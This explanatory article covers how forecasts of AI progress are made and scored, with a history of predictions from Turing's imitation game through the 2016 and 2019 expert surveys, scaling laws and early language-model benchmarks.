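# Forecasts of generative AI progress, and why experts did not expect consumer chatbots so soon

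## Kinds of AI forecast and how they are scored

AI forecasters assign dates and probabilities to advances in artificial intelligence, the release of AI products and the number of people who will use them. The research group AI Impacts has periodically surveyed AI researchers on these topics since 2016. Many other predictions come from forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and company leaders. Much of the interest is now in generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request.

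In mid-2022 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to write a high-school history essay, or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. They expected both to take years, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts, but OpenAI released ChatGPT within months. Yet when Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, graded researchers' short-term predictions from the 2016 survey, he found that they had done a fairly good job. These results differ partly because the two groups were predicting different things, and partly because of how predictions are scored.

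A large language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers that training adjusts) trained on a large amount of text to predict the next piece of text. Given the opening of a letter, it produces a likely continuation, one piece at a time. A chatbot is a program that people converse with, usually by typing. Modern chatbots combine a website or app with a language model that has been further trained to answer questions instead of merely continuing them. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models now outscore PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. A high benchmark score is evidence that a system can solve problems of that sort under test conditions, but not that anyone can buy the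 system.

### Ability, product and use

A capability forecast is a prediction of when some AI system will be able to do a task, whether or not anyone can buy or use it. A product forecast is a prediction of when a company will publicly release a usable product with that ability. An adoption forecast is a prediction of how many people will use the product, how often, or how much they will pay.

Suppose a laboratory's chatbot first holds a sensible half-hour conversation in year one. The owners worry about what it might say, or see no market for it, and don't release it until year four. By year ten, half the adults in the country talk to it every week. Three people who had predicted "chatbots" for years one, four and ten could all claim to be right. Someone who knew everything about the laboratory's research might still have got the release date badly wrong, because it depended on the owners'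 decision.

The gaps can be long or very short. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The last stage in their scheme is slightly different, and is reached when AI measurably affects things like productivity and jobs. They also note that computer scientists usually forecast when an ability will first appear, while economists forecast its effects. So a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 may both be correct.

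Surveys of AI researchers cover the early end of this sequence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. For particular tasks, respondents estimated when each would be "feasible", meaning that a laboratory with ample money and staff could build a system to do it in under a year if it chose to. They had to ignore whether any lab would choose to. By that definition, a task can become feasible before anyone has built a system that does it, let alone sold one.

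Respondents probably do not always keep to the definition. The same survey had two questions about when machines would surpass people at all work. One group considered when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another group considered when machines could do the same for every *occupation*, and their forecast reached 50% in 2116. Occupations are roughly bundles of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are almost 70 years apart, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. The occupation group had first considered specific jobs such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have changed their expectations. They may also have started thinking about adoption, despite instructions not to.

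### Dates, probabilities and ranges

A forecaster can name a median arrival year, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, or give a probability for a fixed date, such as 30% by 2035. Both are points on one curve, which shows the probability that the event has happened by each year and rises from near zero. The two answers should therefore agree. Someone who puts the median forty years away should also give a 50% chance that the event happens within forty years.

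Asking for a year and asking for a probability often produce different forecasts. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had to name the year gave a median of 40 years for machines that surpass people at every task, while those who had to give the probability at 40 years said 30%. For a song good enough for the top forty, Levermore reports that asking for the year produced a median of ten years, but asking for the probability produced only a 27.5% chance within ten years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), on a survey from 2019, reports that timelines were 57% shorter when respondents had to supply the year. In 2023 the two wordings gave 17 and 34 years for the same event.

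These are comparisons between groups, since each respondent saw only one of the wordings throughout, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains. But the wordings were assigned at random, so the same researcher would probably have answered differently if given the other one. Perhaps few people have a complete forecast in mind beforehand, and most form one around whatever number the question supplies. The effect varied by milestone. Levermore compared ten milestones and found that the probability wording produced later forecasts for five, no difference for three and earlier forecasts for two. No one knows which wording is more accurate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, notes that there is no clear guidance on this and averages over both.

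The headline date from such a survey also depends on how analysts process the answers. For ESPAI, they take three year-and-probability pairs from each person, fit a smooth curve to each person's pairs, and average the curves. The published year is where the average curve crosses 50%. Adamczewski (2024) observes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The published year may not match the median respondent's answer, or any respondent's.

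For quantities, such as a benchmark score or a number of users, a range is often more informative. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a repeated survey in which 339 experts, along with proven forecasters and members of the public, give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert's 50th percentile was 18% and the 25th was 9%, meaning that expert saw a three-in-four chance of 9% or more. Such a range expresses one person's uncertainty, which is different from the disagreement between people. Murphy and colleagues estimate that the two contribute about equally to the total variation in their panel's forecasts, so a chart showing only the experts' 50th percentiles leaves out roughly half of the uncertainty.

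Ranges may also make it easier to identify good forecasters. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports simulations in which measuring a person's skill took fewer questions with percentiles than with probabilities.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. A single event is weak evidence of calibration, because something with a 10% chance should still happen one time in ten.

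The idea is familiar in weather forecasting. In the three-page paper *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau set out the standard way to score probabilities and included a check of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. They were overconfident and could have improved by lowering their probabilities. But good calibration is not enough. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

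The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. If an event happened, a forecaster who had given it a 10% chance scores 0.9 squared, or 0.81, on that question. One who had given it 25% scores about 0.56, and one who had given it 50% scores 0.25.

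| Probability given | Cost if the event happens | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Lowering a forecast from 50% to 10% reduces the penalty by 0.24 if the event doesn't happen but increases it by 0.56 if it does.

Brier wanted a scoring method that would give forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed, and some algebra shows why his works. If a person believes the chance is *p* but states *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so stating *p* gives the lowest expected penalty. For someone who believes 30%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 30%, 0.25 for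 saying 50%, and 0.30 for saying zero.

Readers can confuse two versions of the Brier score. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, such as both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. The version commonly used today runs from 0 to 1 and gives half the original score for a yes-or-no question.

### Two simple yardsticks

A Brier score means little by itself because it depends heavily on which questions were asked. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can score 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. If only two of ten listed events happen, the same person can get a better score, 0.20, by answering 0% to every question. A fair test therefore gives all forecasters the same questions and compares their scores with each other and with that of a mechanical rule.

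Two rules are especially useful. The no-change rule is that the next value will equal the latest one, and the trend rule is that the value will keep changing at its recent rate. If the best score on a benchmark was 20% last year and is 35% now, the no-change forecast for next year is 35% and the trend forecast is 50%. A straight-line trend would soon pass 100%, so for tests with a maximum score, analysts often draw the trend on a log-odds scale, which makes the forecast score level off near the maximum.

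These rules are crude but hard to beat. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter on business forecasting, cites a finding that half of the forecasts across a number of companies were no better than the no-change rule. *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* describes a study in which 284 political and economic experts made 28,000 predictions and were usually less accurate than simple extrapolation. Neither result is about AI, but both are a good reason to check whether an AI expert's forecast was more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

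### Who makes the forecasts

AI researchers know the technology and how fast it has advanced. Grace and colleagues caution, however, that these researchers are not experts in forecasting and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect AI's course. They are probably best at forecasting what AI will be able to do, and have no particular edge in predicting what a company will release or what the public will like.

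Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on general questions. Most earned the name by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Its questions were generally geopolitical and looked between a month and a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, so we can only extrapolate from that record to their skill at predicting when a technology will arrive ten years ahead. They bring a method to AI forecasting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide in 2027. He checked the definitions, found the current share, and assumed that it would roughly double each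 year. His estimate was 2.2%, while the median expert's was 7.3%. Mayland attributes the difference to regulation and physical obstacles, which slow the rollout of an ability that already exists.

Online sites such as Metaculus and Manifold pool the predictions of many volunteers or let them trade on outcomes. Sarma and colleagues say these crowds are well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions and react to news faster than an annual survey can. The crowds are weaker on distant events. Participants are self-selected, and some may have a stake in AI companies. The sites also need a narrow, checkable definition of success, which tends to make the predicted date earlier.

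Company leaders have seen systems that outsiders have not, and they have an advantage in forecasting products because they choose the release dates. They also have an incentive to impress investors. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous questions in mathematics. Mayland took this seriously enough to give a 40% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030. That was about twice the median forecast of either the experts or the superforecasters on the panel.

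Members of the public cannot be expected to know what is happening in laboratories, but they know something about what they would use and pay for, which is relevant to forecasting adoption.

### Why grading takes judgement

Scoring a forecast requires deciding whether the event happened, which is often unclear with AI. Levermore counted 10 of 32 milestones from the 2016 survey as met by February 2023, but gave a 90% range of 7 to 15. One difficulty was the word "feasible", because a laboratory may have been able to do something without showing it, and Levermore could count only what was public. Other milestones required subjective judgment. Levermore marked the high-school essay as not yet achieved, about three months after the release of ChatGPT, and another grader could easily have disagreed. Checking early also causes a problem that statisticians call censoring, because only the milestones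 that arrived early can be observed.

Benchmarks are more objective up to a point, but Costa (2026) stresses in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that a score depends on the test procedure as well as the model. The score can change with the version of the benchmark, the instructions to the model, the computing budget and the judge who marks the answers. A forecast of "80% by 2027" that doesn't specify these may be true under one set-up and false under another.

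The detailed rules for resolving a question can almost determine the answer on their own. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, will not count a problem as solved until at least two years after a solution is published, so even a correct proof published in 2026 would come too late for a question about 2027. Mayland found this rule and put his 2027 forecast at 2%. A forecaster who knew far more mathematics but missed the rule could have scored worse.

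Graders also cannot fix every problem caused by a question's wording. The LEAP panel's organisers wanted to know whether experts expected "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but asked them what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. They first reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance that experts gave to rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, shows how much the chance of rapid progress can differ from the chance that the panel will say "rapid". Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would say "rapid" 90% of the time if progress were rapid and 20% of the time if it were not. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. The percentage of panellists who choose "rapid" is a third quantity, and at least one respondent admitted to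 having mixed them up. The organisers corrected their text but defended the indirect question. People may well disagree in 2030 about whether progress has been rapid, but graders can still score the forecasts against a count of the panel's votes.

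## Predictions of talking machines, from Turing to the 2016 expert survey

### Turing's prediction

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known early forecast about conversation with machines. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing then asked what would happen if a computer took the place of one of the players. On the usual reading of his proposal, now called the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell the machine from a human.

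In 1950, Turing believed that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make a computer play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator had at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. He thought it would need to store about a billion binary digits, or roughly 125 megabytes. The computer at Manchester then stored about 165,000 digits. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

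The prediction about the game was a capability forecast, and most commentators think it failed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. The philosopher Jack Copeland has objected that "about fifty years" does not mean exactly fifty, but Turing's mention of the end of the century leaves little room for that defence. Elsewhere Turing was more cautious, expecting an unrestricted version of the test to take at least 100 years. His prediction about language did better, since by 2000 educated people in many circles could discuss the possibility of machine thought without sounding absurd.

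Programs reached the 30% mark about 73 years after Turing's prediction, rather than fifty, if the 2023 result counts. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online test in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4, with the best of their prompts, passed for human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. Turing's interrogator compared a person and a machine directly, and *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used that stricter arrangement with five-minute conversations. Interrogators picked the newer GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions included a persona, and 36% of the time when they did not. Turing's storage estimate was much further off. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, which won 56% of its games with the same persona, consists of 405 billion numbers and needs thousands of times the storage he allowed.

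### ELIZA, the Loebner contests and a bet

The Turing test turned out to be a poor guide to whether a chatbot would be useful. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that replied according to simple rules, passed for human in 22% of games in the 2023 experiment, while GPT-3.5, the kind of model that ChatGPT ran on when it launched, did so in 20%. In the 2025 experiment, ELIZA won 23% of its games and the far more capable GPT-4o, without a persona, won 21%. The persona that helped GPT-4.5 so much was an introverted young person who uses slang. Most interrogators made small talk, and many judged by the style of the replies. A chatbot can help with homework without passing for human, so anyone who didn't expect useful chatbots until a machine passed the Turing test would have expected them too late.

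For many years the main public trial of such programs was the Loebner Prize, established by Hugh Loebner. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* describes its first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. In *The status and future of the Turing test*, Moor (2001) concluded that the 2000 contest had disconfirmed Turing's forecast, and saw no serious competitors on the horizon. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?* reports that the best program in 2008 fooled 3 of 12 judges. That 25% is close to the score ELIZA later received from judges who were probably less expert.

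Few AI researchers were trying to win these contests. Salon (2003) quotes Moor, who organised the 2000 contest, as saying that many AI researchers worked on projects unrelated to human language. The weak programs entered were therefore poor evidence of what a well-funded laboratory could have built.

In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges at a University of Reading competition, and the university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time, according to The Daily Dot. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was not persuaded, although in 2002 he had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass by the end of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) notes that Kurzweil posted a transcript to show Goostman's failings and expected a long run of dubious claims.

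The terms of the bet are much harder than Turing's. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Kurzweil expected success to come from reverse-engineering the brain, but OpenAI did not build GPT-4.5 that way. He may still win, and the 525 forecasters on Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question about the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, together put the chance at 85%.

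### Was AI repeatedly over-hyped?

Muehlhauser (2016) found only one period, from 1956 to about 1973, in which prominent AI researchers were clearly too optimistic about human-level AI. He read histories of the field and traced famous predictions to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His finding conflicts with the common belief that AI researchers have a long history of promising too much, and that we should discount their forecasts accordingly.

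Some predictions from that period were badly wrong. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

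Other famous examples are weaker than they look. Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs, including rough manual work and face-to-face service. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was carelessly written, giving Turing's first name as "Ronald". A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. Only 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

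After 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. AI boomed again in the 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks this boom was mostly about expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. Some were commercially successful, including one that configured computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn one another against exaggeration.

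So the history only partly supports the view that AI was over-hyped. Two episodes, one about human-level AI and the other about products, are too few to calculate how much to discount later forecasts. The surviving predictions are also a poor sample. About 70% of the 65 that Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews. Most early papers on AI gave no dates, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

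Sceptics had a mixed record too. Muehlhauser considers the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms of the AI methods of the day largely correct. In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that there was no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. But in 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had warned that prophecies are usually too conservative, because people tend to extrapolate in a straight line while science and technology tend to grow exponentially.

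### The chatbots of 2016

In the spring of 2016, large technology companies began to promote chatbots as a new way to shop and deal with businesses. Facebook opened its Messenger app to bots on 12 April. In the company's announcement, *Messenger Platform at F8*, Marcus (2016) said that over 900 million people used the app each month. Fortune (2016) reported that more than 40 companies had signed up as partners, including CNN, eBay and Walmart. After a demonstration of a shopping bot, Marcus joked that users would spend "a lot more money than you think".

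Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented bots as an improvement on the telephone. International Business Times' *Facebook's Zuckerberg Releases Messenger Platform With Bot Store And Live Video API* quoted him as saying, "I don't know anyone who likes calling businesses." SiliconANGLE titled its 2016 report *Facebook bids to transform Messenger app into platform for post-app era*. That October, the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2020 the average person would have more conversations with bots than with their spouse.

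In March, Microsoft had released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenager, but took it offline within a day after Twitter users got it to post racist messages. Newton (2016), in *Facebook f8 developer conference 2016 news announcements recap*, wrote that the search for a "killer bot" was off to a rocky start.

The bots that followed mostly handled narrow jobs, such as tracking a parcel or answering common questions, often through menus and prepared replies. In January 2018 Facebook closed M, an assistant that relied on human staff for many requests. Voice assistants reached far more people. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011 and Amazon introduced Alexa in 2014, but their owners mainly used them to play music, set timers and check the weather. People were willing to talk to a machine, but this use didn't show whether they wanted long conversations with one.

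The disappointments gave companies two reasons for caution about chatbots. Customers had seen little that was better than an app or a phone call, and Tay had shown that a bot able to say almost anything could embarrass its owner within hours. Neither is much evidence of how people would respond to a far more capable chatbot, so the popularity of the 2016 bots was a poor basis for forecasting demand for one.

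AI researchers were less optimistic than the companies. Weeks after the Messenger launch, AI Impacts asked some of them when AI would be able to handle telephone banking as well as human operators, without annoying customers more. Those asked to name a year gave a median answer of six years. Even that was probably too early, because both people who later graded the forecasts judged that AI still could not do this by early 2023.

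### The 2016 expert survey

The question was part of the first ESPAI, which ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. AI Impacts and its collaborators contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. The survey covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. It had no question about when a company would release a general-purpose chatbot or how many people would use one.

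The milestone forecasts are less reliable than the number of respondents suggests. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that each researcher considered a random four of the 32 tasks, so each task received only 24 to 52 answers. About half the researchers were asked for years and the rest for probabilities, so the median for a task under one wording may come from only a dozen or so people.

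The table shows some of the medians in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), with verdicts from two later gradings.

| Task | Year of an even chance | Chance by 2026 (other respondents) | Verdict in early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 50% | Met |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 50% | Met |
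| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 50% | Met |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2026 | 65% | Met |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 25% | Disputed |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 50% | Not met |
| Provide telephone banking as well as human operators | 2022 | 40% | Not met |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2021 | 70% | Not met |
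| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 90% | Not met |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2021–22 | 55% | Not met |

Forecasts for the history essay varied widely with the wording of the question. Respondents asked to name a year gave a median of 2023. Those asked for probabilities gave a 25% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance only by 2036. The published estimate of 2026 combined the two groups' answers.

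The difference was even larger for human-level AI, with the same gap between tasks and occupations as in the 2023 survey. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance that AI could do every task after 45 years, but a 50% chance that it could do every occupation only after 122 years. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance within twenty years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

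As in 2023, the occupation group had first considered particular jobs and had also named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Whatever the reason for the gap, researchers' opinions about the distant future cannot have been very settled if such a change could shift them by more than 70 years.

Researchers also disagreed about the date. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74 years. Most were unaware how much opinions varied. AI Impacts found that more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher.

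### How accurate the milestone forecasts were

The shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. Levermore graded the 32 milestones in February 2023, using only the answers of people who had named years. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 to be met by then, and found that 10 had been. Their Brier score was 0.21. He had first published 0.19, but changed it after reconsidering two milestones, one on StarCraft and one on programs that explain their moves in games.

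Levermore then tested whether different dates would have scored better. The researchers' score would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected it to take two-thirds as long. Smaller shifts, by a factor of 1.2, gave 0.25 and 0.24. So the researchers had the overall speed of progress about right, at least for these tasks over these years.

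They were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. A forecast that gave all 32 milestones the same 28% chance, which implies the same total of 9, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the researchers' 0.21. Levermore's method was slightly unfair to them, because he usually rounded their probabilities down to the nearest figure they had given. He estimates that his shortcuts worsened the score by 5 to 10%, so a fairer figure might be 0.19 or 0.20, which is still only modestly better than the uniform forecast.

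Levermore was more impressed by how well the researchers told the tasks apart. When he randomly reassigned their forecasts among the milestones, the Brier score rose to 0.31. But this was a single random draw, and it attached some confident forecasts to the wrong tasks, which the Brier score penalizes heavily. The uniform forecast is a fairer comparison for someone who knows roughly how many milestones to expect but not which ones.

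The writer Scott Alexander reached a similar verdict by a simpler method. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), he compared the median date for each milestone in the survey of 352 experts with the year in which it happened. He counted six forecasts as too early and six as too late, and concluded that the researchers had been "just right" overall. By the dates in his table, however, at least seven were too early.

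Alexander was especially struck by the essay forecast of 2023, which he counted as exactly right. However, only 42 of the 352 researchers considered the essay, and the 2023 date came from the roughly twenty of them who were asked to name a year. The rest of the 42 answered a different version of the question and were much less optimistic.

The even split between early and late arrivals is also weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because the data are censored. All six milestones that arrived early had a median forecast date of 2026. In 2023, a milestone with that date could be early or still pending, but not yet late. Another nine with the same date were still pending. The researchers would look too optimistic overall if most of those nine turned out to be late, and too pessimistic if several arrived in the next year or two.

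Both gradings show that progress differed by kind of task. Levermore judged that AI had advanced faster than expected at generating text and writing code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Programs answered open-ended questions and wrote simple Python code about four or five years before the median dates. Laundry folding, StarCraft and Angry Birds were overdue, although the researchers had been 90% sure AI would master Angry Birds by 2022. Poker was an exception among the games. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, just when the researchers had expected.

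Not all language tasks came early. By Alexander's dating, AI could answer simple factual questions about a year later than forecast, and neither grader thought that it could yet translate as well as a fluent amateur or replace a telephone banker. The evidence that AI was slow to master games is also weaker than it looks, because the experts forecast what a laboratory *could* do, while the graders could count only what someone had publicly done. Perhaps no leading laboratory was interested enough in Angry Birds to try it. A language model, by contrast, can pass several milestones at once without anyone building a separate system for each.

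The verdicts are open to dispute, although the two graders disagreed only about the history essay, which Alexander thought AI could write and Levermore did not. The survey required an essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. After the grading appeared, a reader had ChatGPT write about whaling and the industrial revolution, and a history teacher gave the result 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a top mark. Levermore thought that GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following month, probably met the standard, but when he recalculated the score with the essay counted as a success, it was still 0.21. The disagreement over the essay matters less than his range of 7 to 15 for the number of milestones met.

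A good record over six years does not show that researchers can forecast the next thirty. When AI Impacts repeated the questions in mid-2022, researchers gave dates that soon proved far too late. The 2016 survey also contained at least one large error that nobody could have detected in 2023. Researchers who were asked to name a year thought AI would need 35 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, but it reached that level in about nine.

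## Language models outrun the first benchmark forecasts, 2019 to mid-2022

The researchers surveyed in 2016 had been too cautious about text and code. A strong sign of this came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI had trained it only on web pages, but it could continue a made-up news story coherently for several paragraphs and produce crude summaries and translations. The company held back the largest version for about nine months because it feared people would use it to mass-produce false news and spam.

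GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with much the same design but 175 billion parameters. A user could show it a few examples of a task, such as customer comments labelled as complaints or praise, and it would often label the next comment correctly. Before then, developers usually had to train a model separately for each task. OpenAI let developers pay to use GPT-3 in their own programs, but did not offer the public a chatbot.

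### Scaling laws

A few months before GPT-3 appeared, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a language model's errors shrink as the model grows. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They measured error by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long test text. The loss is 2.3 if the model always gives the right token a 10% chance, 1.6 if it always gives it a 20% chance, and zero if it is always certain and right.

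For models with plenty of training text, the results fitted a simple formula, called a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

Here L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. N_c and α are constants that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their results. N_c was about 88 trillion, but its value depends on how one splits text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent α, which determines how fast the loss falls as N grows, was 0.076. Doubling N therefore multiplies the loss by 2 to the power −0.076, or about 0.95, which is a cut of about 5%. Similar formulas hold for the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050.

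GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. By the formula, such an increase would cut the loss by about 30% given enough text, roughly the same as raising the probability assigned to the right token from 10% to 20%.

The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it implies that the loss falls towards zero, and no one can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version with a minimum, L = L_∞ + A·C^(−α), where C is size, data or computing power and L_∞ is the loss that remains however large C becomes. Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to fail at or before about a trillion parameters, though they thought this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten.

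*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) recommended that developers with ten times the computing power train a model about five times larger on about twice as much text. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found it better to increase both about threefold. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the two teams also measured model size differently, since only DeepMind counted the vocabulary parameters. Anyone who relied on the 2020 advice would have underestimated what a given computing budget could achieve.

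An accurate forecast of a model's loss is not enough to predict which abilities the model will have. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of them routine, so the same small improvement could come from slightly better guesses at common words or from learning to do arithmetic.

Performance on tasks with many steps can also improve suddenly. If a problem takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of such problems, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 60%. Kaplan and colleagues compared the smooth improvement in loss to economic growth, where the total rises smoothly but doesn't show which technologies are behind it. In 2020, a forecaster could have estimated the loss of a model ten times larger than GPT-3 quite well without knowing whether it would be able to do algebra.

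### The 2019 survey

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers for *Forecasting AI Progress* between September 2019 and March 2020, after the release of GPT-2 but before GPT-3. The analysis included forecasts from 296 people who had published at the same two conferences as the 2016 respondents. Together, they gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2060, compared with 2058 when Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers by the same method. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed 49 of the 2016 respondents, whose combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change in such a small group could be due to chance.

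Forecasts of nearer milestones, by contrast, moved earlier for 13 of 18 milestones in the 2019 survey, even though Zhang and colleagues had asked when someone would publicly achieve each one, not just when it would be feasible. The date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, which Zhang and colleagues thought might reflect recent progress in language models. The date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier. But those asked to name a year for the Putnam still gave a median of 12.5 years, or about 2032, and AI reached that level around 2025.

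Zhang and colleagues also counted the milestones reached by the start of 2022. They found two where the 2016 forecasts implied about four, and one where the 2019 forecasts implied between one and two. These differences were small enough that they could have been due to chance. Still, eleven months before ChatGPT, there was no sign in these counts that researchers had been too pessimistic.

But this count was strict. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that language models might already be able to write the history essay or answer simple factual questions, but they knew of no tests of the latest models on those tasks. One milestone did come as a surprise. In 2019 the researchers predicted that AI would beat professional game testers at all Atari games by 2024, but DeepMind announced a program that beat the human benchmark about six months after they made that forecast.

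### The 2021 forecasting contest

Benchmarks avoid much of this trouble. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest to forecast scores on four of them, including MMLU and MATH, which his group had helped create.

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many taken from practice papers for university-level exams. Random guessing scores 25%. When the test appeared in September 2020, GPT-3 scored 44%, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

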